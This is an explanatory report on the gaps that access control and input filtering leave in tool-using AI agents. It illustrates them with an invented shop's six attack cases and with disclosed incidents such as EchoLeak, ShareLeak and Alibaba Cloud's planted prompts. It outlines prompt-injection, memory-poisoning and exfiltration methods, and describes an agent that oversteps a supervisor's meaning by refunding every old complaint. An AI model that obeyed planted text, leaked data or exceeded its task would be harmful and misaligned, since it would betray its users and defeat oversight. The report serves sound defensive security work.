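# What access control and runtime detection leave unprotected in tool-using AI agents

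## How agents get permission to act and how their behaviour is screened

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model receives a request, selects a function such as "search the inbox" or "send a payment", gets the result back as text and uses it to choose the next step. Companies use these agents to handle email, query databases, write code and move money. The agents need credentials for this work, and they also process a lot of text written by people their users have never met.

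Access control and runtime detection are both safeguards adapted from older computer security. Access control limits which systems and tools an agent can reach. Runtime detection screens the agent's inputs, outputs and actions for signs of attack while it works. Some attacks get past both because the credential is valid, the tool is permitted and nothing looks malicious.

### One turn of the loop

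Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill in a text file. The host program (the software around the model) sends the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model cannot open the file itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model "never runs anything on its own" but writes a structured request, which outside code carries out.

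The agent's first request, or tool call, specifies a file-reading tool and gives the filename as its argument. The host program runs the tool and adds the result, called the tool output, to the conversation. The model processes the conversation again, extracts a payee, an amount and an account number from the bill, and issues a second tool call that passes them to the payment tool. The bank returns a confirmation, and the model generates a message to the user that the bill is paid.

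The user never mentioned an account number; it came from a file that somebody else wrote. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a task like this "param-open", meaning that the user names the action and leaves the details to the content. In an "action-open" task, the user leaves the choice of action to the content as well. Ma and colleagues observe that everyday requests are seldom fully specified, because people delegate to avoid spelling everything out.

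### Identities, roles, tokens and MCP

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization determines whether the requested action is allowed. Access control covers both, along with the mechanisms that enforce them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes between authentication and authorization because one can fail while the other works. For example, a service may correctly identify the agent making a call but have no evidence that the agent's user approved it.

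The simplest way to grant permissions is by role. An administrator attaches a set of permissions to a role such as "support assistant", and every person or agent in that role gets them. Roles define what someone in a job may do in general, but Surapani and colleagues consider them too coarse for individual decisions, because what a support assistant should be able to do varies with the customer, the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

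OAuth, a widely used web standard, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends the person to an authorization server, where they log in and approve the access. The server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the program attaches to each later request. The token carries scopes, which are short labels such as "files:read" that each name a kind of operation. The service that holds the data checks the token on every request, and returns error 401 if there is no valid token or error 403 if the token is valid but lacks the necessary scope.

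A scope specifies which kinds of operation the account holder has allowed a program to perform. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope like "email.send" does not encode the recipient, the limits on content or the task that the email is supposed to serve. Extensions to OAuth and newer kinds of delegation token can carry some of that detail.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. By July 2026, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the maintainers' release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client inside the host program requests a list of the tools an MCP server offers and shows it to the model. Whenever the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments. MCP specifies how a call travels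 from model to tool, but it doesn't cover whether the call is a good idea.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For servers that run over the web and use it, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) prescribes OAuth. The server must check that the token was meant for that server, and the client should request only the scopes it needs. MCP's *Tools* (2026) adds that a server may limit its list of tools to fit the caller's scopes, and that a human should always be able to deny a call. In such standards, "should" marks a recommendation, which developers can decline.

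As of the July 2026 version of the specification, each web request carries the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway (a checkpoint between agent and server) can authorize the call without opening the message body. A gateway that relies on the header can identify a call to the payment tool but not who gets the money, unless the tool's developer has marked that argument for copying into a header too. The specification also permits a server to work out the required scopes from the arguments of the particular request, so finer checks are possible, but each developer has to build them.

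### What the detectors can see

Runtime detectors differ mainly in which stage of the agent's run they check. A classifier on incoming text checks tool outputs before the model reads them, looking for passages that resemble an attempt to take over the agent. Some designs stop the run when the classifier raises an alarm. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, the classifier instead adds a warning to the conversation to treat the passage as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. Such a classifier checks the text before the agent acts on it, when the consequences are still unknown. It can therefore miss a bill with the wrong account number, because nothing in the bill reads like an instruction to the agent.

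A check on outgoing text scans what the agent is about to show or send, and can catch sensitive data such as passwords, card numbers or customer records. It has much less evidence of a problem when the text is harmless in itself and only the recipient is wrong.

Monitors of tool calls sit between the model's request and its execution. They receive the tool's name, the arguments and usually some of the preceding conversation. Anthropic's auto mode also has such a monitor, a second model that judges each action against a set of criteria in place of a human approver. *StepGuard* (2026) likewise puts a guard model in front of tool execution. These monitors are better placed than text filters to detect that an action has drifted from the request, but they may have little information about what the action affects, such as whether an account belongs to the electricity company. The service that receives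 the call has records of its own accounts, but often it can tell only whose credential was used. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a general tradeoff, in which checks closer to the model have more information about the task but less power to enforce anything than checks closer to the resource.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Most of these detectors look for prompt injection. In the direct form, the user writes something meant to override the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent later reads on behalf of an innocent user, and the agent follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling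 the model to approve the application, and the model does so.

Direct and indirect attacks pose different problems for access control. A user who attacks an agent directly gains something only by reaching powers reserved for the operator or other users. An outsider who succeeds with an indirect attack gets whatever powers the user has. The outsider may try to make the agent call a tool the user never asked for or, as Ma and colleagues note, call the requested tool with different arguments.

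Parameterised queries largely fixed a similar weakness in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot treat the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool output all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it processes them all in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can wrap outside text in markers and train models to give it less weight, but David C describes these measures as overlaying a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have it. He thinks prompt injection may never be largely eliminated the way SQL injection was, and recommends thinking of the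 model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The phrase "confused deputy" goes back to a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Hardy recalls in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it had the compiler write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. This required giving the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

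The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked its license and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

None of the obvious repairs worked. The compiler could not refuse to write files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to write there. It could not refuse all output to SYSX, because the name did not exist when programmers wrote that part of the code and some people were entitled to put output there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy writes that the code had been correct until the company added the license.

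Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used its own license to write statistics and the customer's permissions to write debugging output, but it could not specify which authority it was using for which file. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

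A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone with less authority induces to misuse it. An agent with an inbox and a payment tool fits this description. It holds the user's authority and reads text from strangers, and when it issues a call, nothing in the call records whose instruction prompted it. Surapani and colleagues list some differences between such an agent and the Tymshare compiler. The compiler followed fixed code, while a model's choice is probabilistic and depends on everything in its prompt. An agent's authority may be spread over a user, an operator, several sub-agents and outside services. Tymshare's customer also made an explicit request, whereas the agent's attacker leaves a sentence in a document.

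David C holds that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model. Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about capabilities, which in principle remove the excess authority that an outsider could exploit, though they concede that a capability as broad as "the email service" still grants too much.

### Measuring attacks

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Many of these figures come from the benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has ordinary tasks (such as the bill payment above), a set of attacker goals, and places in the data where an outsider's text could plausibly appear, such as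 the body of an email. The benchmark pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 pairs. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs in version 1.2.1, 560 of them in the office suite.

When the agent finishes, fixed code checks the simulated world for outcomes such as money reaching the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three scores. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The utility scores matter because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate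 of zero.

Studies define these measures differently. *SecOPD* counts utility under attack whenever the user's task succeeds, so a run in which the agent pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker counts towards both utility and attack success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tries seven phrasings on each of 130 pairs and counts each of the 910 combinations as an attempt. Its strict measure requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, while its relaxed measure also counts failed tries at the harmful action. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a pair as compromised if any of several attacks works.

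*aiAuthZ* (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on two current models in the banking setting, and with no defence it succeeded in none of 20 pairs for either model. Across the paper's tests under attack, however, the two models issued seven tool calls that served the attacker, and an external gateway blocked them. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and the attack is old and has fixed wording. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with an adaptive attack, which an attacker revises against the defence in place, and found that fixed attacks often make a defence look much safer than it is. A low success rate may also be less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, which is a simplification, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

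In one of the original AgentDojo experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any outside text, then removed the rest. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%, largely because many tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or paying. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so restricting the tools gives no protection in those cases.

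In the bill payment, for example, the token and its scopes establish that the agent may use the payment tool, which it needs to pay the bill. They can't show whether the user wanted to pay this amount to this account, because the user said only to pay the bill and the token records nothing more. If someone has altered the account number in the file, the agent sends the bank the same credential, scope and tool name as it would for the unaltered bill, and only the account number differs.

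## Six kinds of attack that pass both checks, in one worked example

The altered account number in the bill is one way past both safeguards. An invented online shop can illustrate that one and five others.

### The shop and its safeguards

Suppose the shop uses an agent to answer support tickets. The agent has four tools, which let it read a ticket, read a customer record, issue a refund of up to £200 and send an email. A refund call takes an order number, an amount and a destination account. The call includes the account because some customers have closed the card they paid with.

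The shop has set up its access control properly. The agent has its own identity, its token is scoped to these four tools only, and the refund service rejects any amount over £200. An input filter scans each ticket before the model reads it and blocks text that resembles an attempt to take over the agent.

The shop wants the agent to act on tickets, so a customer's message is both text from a stranger and a legitimate request. A rule against acting on requests in tickets would block refunds for honest customers as well as attacks.

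### A. The attacker chooses the refund account

A customer returns a £60 kettle and asks for a refund. An attacker who has learned the order number emails the support address with new bank details, and the shop's software files the message in the customer's ticket. The agent reads the thread, takes the most recent account number and sends the £60 to the attacker.

The refund service identifies the agent correctly, finds the right scope in its token and accepts an amount under £200. The filter allows the bank details because many legitimate refund tickets contain them. Knowing who supplied the account number would have exposed the attack, but neither check has that record.

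*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) draws a related distinction in proposing SARA, a check that sits between an agent and its tools. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can get the file's identifier only from a search result, and using it fills in a detail of an action the user has already authorized. If the same search result asks for a copy to go to an outside address, obeying it would add a recipient the user never authorized. The paper calls filling in the identifier "runtime instantiation" and adding the recipient "authority expansion".

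If the shop sends refunds only to the card used for the purchase, a new refund account expands the agent's authority. If customers may name another account, the account number is an ordinary missing detail, and the only problem is that the attacker supplied it.

### B. A message reports an approval that never happened

A customer wants to return a £180 coat three months after the deadline. The ticket contains a false claim that a manager has already agreed to an exception. The agent's instructions allow manager-approved exceptions, so the agent issues the refund.

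Nothing in the ticket tells the agent to ignore its instructions. An honest customer could write the same sentence after a phone call with a manager. A filter that has only the text can't distinguish true and false reports with identical wording, so it can block the false ones only by blocking the true ones at the same rate.

Authentication verifies the agent's identity but not the manager's. Authorization allows refunds up to £200 for any reason. Neither check establishes whether a manager approved this exception, which the shop could establish only from a record that customers cannot write to.

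Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a human authorized. They consider such calls more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because authenticated calls look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

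### C. Permitted steps add up to a leak

An attacker wants personal details about one of the shop's customers in order to impersonate them elsewhere. Over a week, the attacker opens several tickets about the customer's order, asking in one where the parcel is going, in another which phone number the courier has, and in another what else is in the delivery. The shop lets the agent give any one of these details to someone who quotes the order number, so by the end of the week the attacker has all of them.

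Every read and email is within the agent's scopes, and the filter finds only ordinary questions. The shop keeps no running record of what the agent has disclosed about this customer, and to whom. The shop can lose money in the same way, through several refunds that each stay under the limit.

Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem in database security, in which someone extracts protected information through a series of queries that each look safe. They caution that remedies such as auditing queries or adding noise to the answers do not transfer directly, because an agent combines varied tool outputs through natural language. They propose seven requirements for agent authorization and review ten families of mechanism against them. A limit on the combined effect of permitted calls is the only requirement that no family fully covers.

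### D. A planted note waits for a later session

Now suppose the agent keeps notes between sessions so it doesn't have to relearn how the shop works. In March, an attacker posing as a supplier opens a ticket saying that refunds for one brand now go through a different account. The agent has no refund to make, and it saves the detail as a note. In May, an honest customer returns a product of that brand, and the agent follows its note and sends the refund to the attacker's account.

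The filter scans the planted text once, in March, when it looks like routine bookkeeping. In May the only new text is a legitimate ticket. Scanning the agent's notes as well would turn up only the same harmless-looking sentence. The agent's credential is valid in both months, so the access check passes too. Neither check takes into account that the note came from a stranger's ticket.

Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content becoming trusted internal state. They cite work by Patlan and colleagues showing that agents can be more vulnerable to injections through memory than to direct ones, because the model treats a planted entry as established context. Memory can also cause harm without an attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent failures, gives the example of an agent that recalls an earlier user's health data in a new session.

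### E. A person approves more than the screen shows

Suppose an employee must approve every email with an attachment. A customer asks for a copy of an invoice, and someone else has added a message to the ticket asking for the paperwork to go to a colleague too. The agent prepares an email to the customer, copies in the colleague and attaches the whole ticket history, which includes the customer's home address. The employee sees only the customer's name, the subject line and the start of the reply on the approval screen, and approves the email.

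This email is formally better authorized than anything in the earlier cases, because a real employee with the right to approve it did so. The filter detects only a routine request for a copy. The second recipient and the extra attachment would have exposed the problem, but they appear only in the tool call, not on the screen.

According to Surapani and colleagues, a bare "Allow this action?" prompt makes the person approving it a confused deputy, because they cannot see what authority they are lending. A more detailed prompt would not help if the details were false. In *Agentic Security* (2026), the security specialist Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that reports a supplier payment as safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced that verification, and a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment.

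### F. Nobody plants any text

An impostor opens a ticket in a customer's name, quotes an order number and says the old email address no longer works. Over several friendly messages, the impostor persuades the agent to send the order details to a new address. The messages contain no hidden instructions for the filter to find. The shop has authenticated the agent but hasn't verified that the person writing to it is the customer, which determines whether the agent should send the details.

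SARA would have trouble here too if the shop treated the ticket's author as the user. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* takes the user's request as the trusted root of authorization, and in this case the impostor wrote the request.

An agent can also overstep its task with no outsider involved. A supervisor tells the shop's agent to clear the old complaints, meaning close the tickets that customers have abandoned. The agent instead refunds every complaint more than a month old. The refunds pass both checks because each is under £200, the token is valid, the tickets are genuine, and neither check has a record of what the supervisor meant.

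Syed and colleagues list a similar mistake, in which an agent deletes active files because they match the word "old". Sotiropoulos describes an attack with almost the same result, in which a crafted input leads an agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. In both cases, the service that stores the data would receive permitted deletion requests under a valid credential.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* defines a violation as any executed call that the user's request and the legitimate progress of the task do not permit. A violation counts as a successful injection only if untrusted content induced it. The unwanted refunds are therefore violations but not injections, so an attack success rate would leave them out.

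| Case | Authentication and authorization | Input filter | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Altered refund account | Right agent, right scope, under £200 | Ordinary bank details | Who supplied the account number |
| B. False approval | Right agent, permitted refund, no check on the manager | A plain report of an approval | Whether a manager approved the exception |
| C. Leak in small steps | Every read and email within scope | Ordinary questions | What the agent has already disclosed, and to whom |
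| D. Planted note | Valid credential in both sessions | Dull bookkeeping in March, an honest ticket in May | Where the note came from |
| E. Incomplete approval | Permitted email, approved by a real employee | A request for a copy | The recipient and attachment missing from the screen |
| F. Impostor | Right agent, no check on the customer | A polite request | Whether the writer is the customer |
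| F. Overstepping agent | Right agent, each refund under £200 | Honest tickets | What the supervisor meant |

### Why stacking the two layers does not help

Two safeguards are better than one when each catches some of what the other misses. If a filter missed one attack in ten and access control independently missed one in ten, only one in a hundred would pass both. In the shop, access control allows all of these attacks, because the agent needs the same tools for its ordinary work. The two safeguards together therefore stop only the attacks that the filter catches, and the filter has to distinguish those attacks from genuine tickets with closely similar text.

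Surapani and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector establishes only whether untrusted text is present, not whether the operation it requests is authorized. Every ticket in the shop is untrusted text, so a better filter would not show which tickets request authorized operations.

They separate the facts a decision needs into two graphs, or networks of connected points. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. In the shop, it runs from the owners to the agent and on to the refund service. The information graph records where content came from and where it can go. The attacker's account number travels from an email to the ticket, then to the model and into the refund call. The ticket system belongs in both graphs because the agent needs permission to use it and it also supplies text written by strangers. A sound decision about a tool call uses both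 graphs to establish what authority is available and whether the content behind the call should be allowed to use it.

The shop's access control checks only the last link in the delegation graph, between the agent and the tool. Its filter examines text at one point in the information graph and doesn't record where the text came from or where it goes. A full information graph would expose the altered account (A), the slow leak (C) and the planted note (D). The false approval, the impostor and the overstepping agent (B and F) are gaps in the delegation graph, since the manager, the customer and the supervisor never gave the authority that the agent used. The incomplete approval (E) involves both graphs, because the employee authorized a smaller email than the one the agent sent, and the second address came from a stranger.

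In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. A checkpoint with both graphs stops the assistant from fetching the salary data and from sending the email, without having to recognize the text as malicious.

Whether this email is blocked depends on where the check is placed. A gateway at the email service has only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, so it must either block all outside email or let this one through. A wrapper around the email tool can restrict recipients but can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A guard that follows the whole run can distinguish them, but only the email service itself can stop a call that bypasses the guard.

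The calendar is an easier case than the shop. Summarizing meetings doesn't require sending email, so the user never gave the agent authority to send any. The shop did authorize its agent to issue refunds, and most refund details come from tickets. A rule that keeps untrusted content away from the refund tool would therefore block refunds to honest customers too, unless the check could establish who wrote each detail.

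### How the cases compare with OWASP's list

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its rankings of web security flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed. The list sorts risks by how they arise, and five of its ten entries closely match attacks in the shop example.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Closest case in the shop |
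|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent's aims or decisions | B |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | A, C |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent gains authority it should not have | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is compromised | None |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs harmful code | None |
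| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted memory or context affects later behaviour | D |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust an agent's output too much | E |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts outside its intended function | F, overstepping agent |

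Some of the attacks match their entries only loosely. The false approval doesn't change the agent's goal, only its belief about what a manager decided. It fits ASI01 under the broader rule in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, because that rule includes content that redirects an agent's decisions. The impostor has no entry of its own. ASI02 is the closest match for the shop's general problem, since Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, says it covers harmful sequences of tool calls that remain "in policy".

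The list also covers risks that the shop avoids by having one agent, four fixed tools and no way to run code. For ASI03, Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant with a powerful GitHub token. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff, and an attacker uses that agent to make a private repository public. Better access control could prevent this, because the second agent should never have had the token. In the ASI08 example, a security agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other agents trust the alert and shut down parts of the network. The shop would face such risks if it added a second agent.

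The evidence behind the entries is uneven. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites a real incident for six of the ten, but none for ASI09, the entry closest to the incomplete approval. All 451 records that *The Agent Incident Registry* classes as within the list's scope fit at least one entry, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the count leaves out records beyond that scope.

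*The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "excessive agency", meaning more power than a system's task requires, rose from sixth place to third in 2026 on OWASP's separate list for language model applications. The shop's agent needs all four tools for its job, so it has little excess power to remove. OWASP's labels also don't specify what information a check would need. The altered account and the slow leak both fall under ASI02, but the shop would need to know who wrote the account number to catch the first and have a history of disclosures to catch the second.

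## Attacks and failures recorded in deployed systems

The shop is invented, but researchers have made real products leak data in similar ways. Most of the named cases are demonstrations. A research team builds a working attack, reports it to the vendor and usually publishes once there is a fix. This proves that the attack was possible, but it doesn't show that anyone used it against a real victim. There is less evidence of people planting instructions for their own ends, and much of it looks more like advertising or pranks than theft.

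### EchoLeak and the leaks that followed it

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their email, files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract this material by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack. The employee didn't have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email and internal documents, followed instructions hidden in the email and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

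Every permission used in this attack was valid. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and the attacker needed no account at the company. Microsoft also used a classifier to screen incoming text for injected instructions, but this email read like an ordinary request to a colleague and got through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser blocked content from unapproved sites, but a Microsoft service on the approved list relayed the request. The link filter and the approved list had ordinary software faults that Microsoft could fix. The classifier's miss is harder to fix because genuine emails can read much like this one.

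Aim's Gruss told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month, before Aim published in June. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Those options address the cause more directly, but an assistant that ignores outside email also misses information its user may need.

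EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call a "real-world" exploit, affected a real product, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as controlled research and notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

A year later, the same team, now at Cato Networks, found three more ways for an email to make Copilot leak data without a click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed them on 3 December 2026. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of them. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed one in September and the other two in November. Cato knows of no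 affected customers.

Others had found leaks in related Microsoft products earlier in the year. The security company Varonis (2026) disclosed one in Copilot's enterprise search that a single click on a link could trigger. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. Opening such an email could load external images and leak data through the image URLs, even though the email itself never left the user's inbox.

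| Disclosed | Leak | How the data got out | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | EchoLeak | An image address, relayed by a Teams service | Ask Copilot a question |
| May 2026 | Copilot Cowork | Images in emails to the user's own inbox | Open the message |
| June 2026 | SearchLeak | A request that a server made for the attacker | Click a link |
| December 2026 | ReLeak, images | An image address that Bing fetched | Ask Copilot a question |
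| December 2026 | ReLeak, files | A link in a document that Copilot created | Ask Copilot a question |
| December 2026 | ReLeak, code | Code run in a sandbox meant to have no network access | Ask Copilot a question |

Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak and ReLeak blocked the routes for leaking data that the researchers had reported. Meanwhile, as Faisal points out, Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, and each new ability created another way for data to leak. An outsider's text could still influence an assistant that had access to private files.

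### ShareLeak, a flagged request that went through anyway

In November 2025, the security company Capsule found a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for companies that want to build their own agents. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-21520 and nicknamed ShareLeak. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describes how it affected agents that process submissions from a public web form. The platform joined the text of the form directly to the agent's own instructions, so a stranger could use a comment field to redirect the agent.

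In Capsule's test, the agent looked up customer records in lists it had permission to read and emailed them to an outside address through an Outlook action it had permission to use. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. A separate filter for outgoing sensitive data did not trigger because the email was sent through an authorized action.

Unlike the shop attacks, which gave the filter nothing to detect, ShareLeak triggered a detector, but nothing blocked the request. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) explains why a flagged request could still run. VentureBeat's headline implies that the leak happened after the patch, but the article gives no such date.

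Microsoft patched the service on 15 January 2026, and customers had nothing to install. The official record, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the severity at 7.5. It includes an entry from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed exploitation as "none" on 24 January.

The engineer Nik Kale argues in SC Media's *After the identity fix* that the patch closed one route for data but did not fix the confused deputy problem. An earlier fix to Copilot Studio, for a flaw described in Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, gives this view some support. The researchers' tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that blocked their particular text.

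Capsule found a similar flaw, which it called PipeLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. A stranger could fill in a public sales enquiry form, and when an employee later asked the agent to review it, the agent would email customer records to the stranger. Salesforce had fixed an earlier leak by restricting the web addresses its agents could contact, but the restriction did not cover email. Salesforce called the new leak "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that a system is "not really an agent" if a person must approve its every operation.

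TechTarget's *News brief* reports that Salesforce addressed the issue, but VentureBeat, citing Capsule, reports that the email route remained open at publication. Capsule has a commercial interest, since it sells software that checks agents' tool calls and announced $7 million in funding on the day it published. Microsoft's own record confirms the Copilot Studio flaw, so this interest is more a reason for caution about Capsule's buying advice than about whether that flaw existed.

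### Attacks that come through other software

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which a malicious MCP server obtained a user's WhatsApp message history without having access to WhatsApp. The user's agent was connected to both the malicious server and a legitimate WhatsApp server. The malicious server offered a tool that seemed harmless, then changed the tool's description after the user had approved it. The new description led the agent to send the message history to the attacker through the WhatsApp server.

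The WhatsApp connection worked as designed, because the call came from the user's own agent. A client that kept a fingerprint of the approved description could detect the change, but it would miss a description that was malicious from the start.

Over about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents through routes ranging from a browser extension to poisoned memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) begins with Manifold Security's attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start with a click, but it did not check whether the user had made that click. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the assistant then read the data silently.

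No text from a stranger reached the model in this attack, so a filter on incoming text would have had nothing to screen. The request seemed to come from the user, who had already given the assistant access to those accounts. The faked click is closer to a conventional bug, although Constantin presents all four July attacks as one shared flaw. A browser can tell a real click from a simulated one, but software has no comparable test for whether a sentence in an email is honest. The attack also requires a hostile extension on the user's machine.

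### Companies that plant instructions

Some injections come from identifiable businesses. In December 2026, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions addressed to his AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the instructions called for information his queries to the cloud service didn't need, including the computer's login name, its public network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools.

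Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text and said the prompts were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It promised to stop sending countermeasures as prompts. Its explanation doesn't account for the developer getting the same response to a single request that carried the tool's exact identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer supplied no information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

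The developer's agent was using the official tool for ordinary work, and the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain. Authentication correctly identified the sender of the instructions, but it could not establish whether the agent should obey them. An allowlist of trusted services would not have helped either, since a customer of Alibaba Cloud would naturally put Alibaba Cloud on it.

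Microsoft found the technique in commercial use, identifying over 50 distinct prompts that 31 companies in 14 industries had deployed to bias the recommendations of AI assistants. An assistant influenced this way might favour one supplier in a report, with no obvious sign to the reader. Microsoft's count does not measure how many recommendations the prompts changed.

### Google's search of the public web

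The broadest count comes from Google's April 2026 security post *AI threats in the wild*. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of known prompt injections. Most of these matches were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then checked the intent of each passage and whether it fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

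Most of the genuine injections were pranks or were meant to guide AI summaries, promote a business or keep agents away. One of the harsher deterrents lured agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number designed to steal data, which were less sophisticated than attacks researchers had published in 2025. Some others were meant to delete files on the reader's machine, but Google considered the example it published unlikely to succeed.

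Google reports that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no totals, so the number of pages involved is unknown. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

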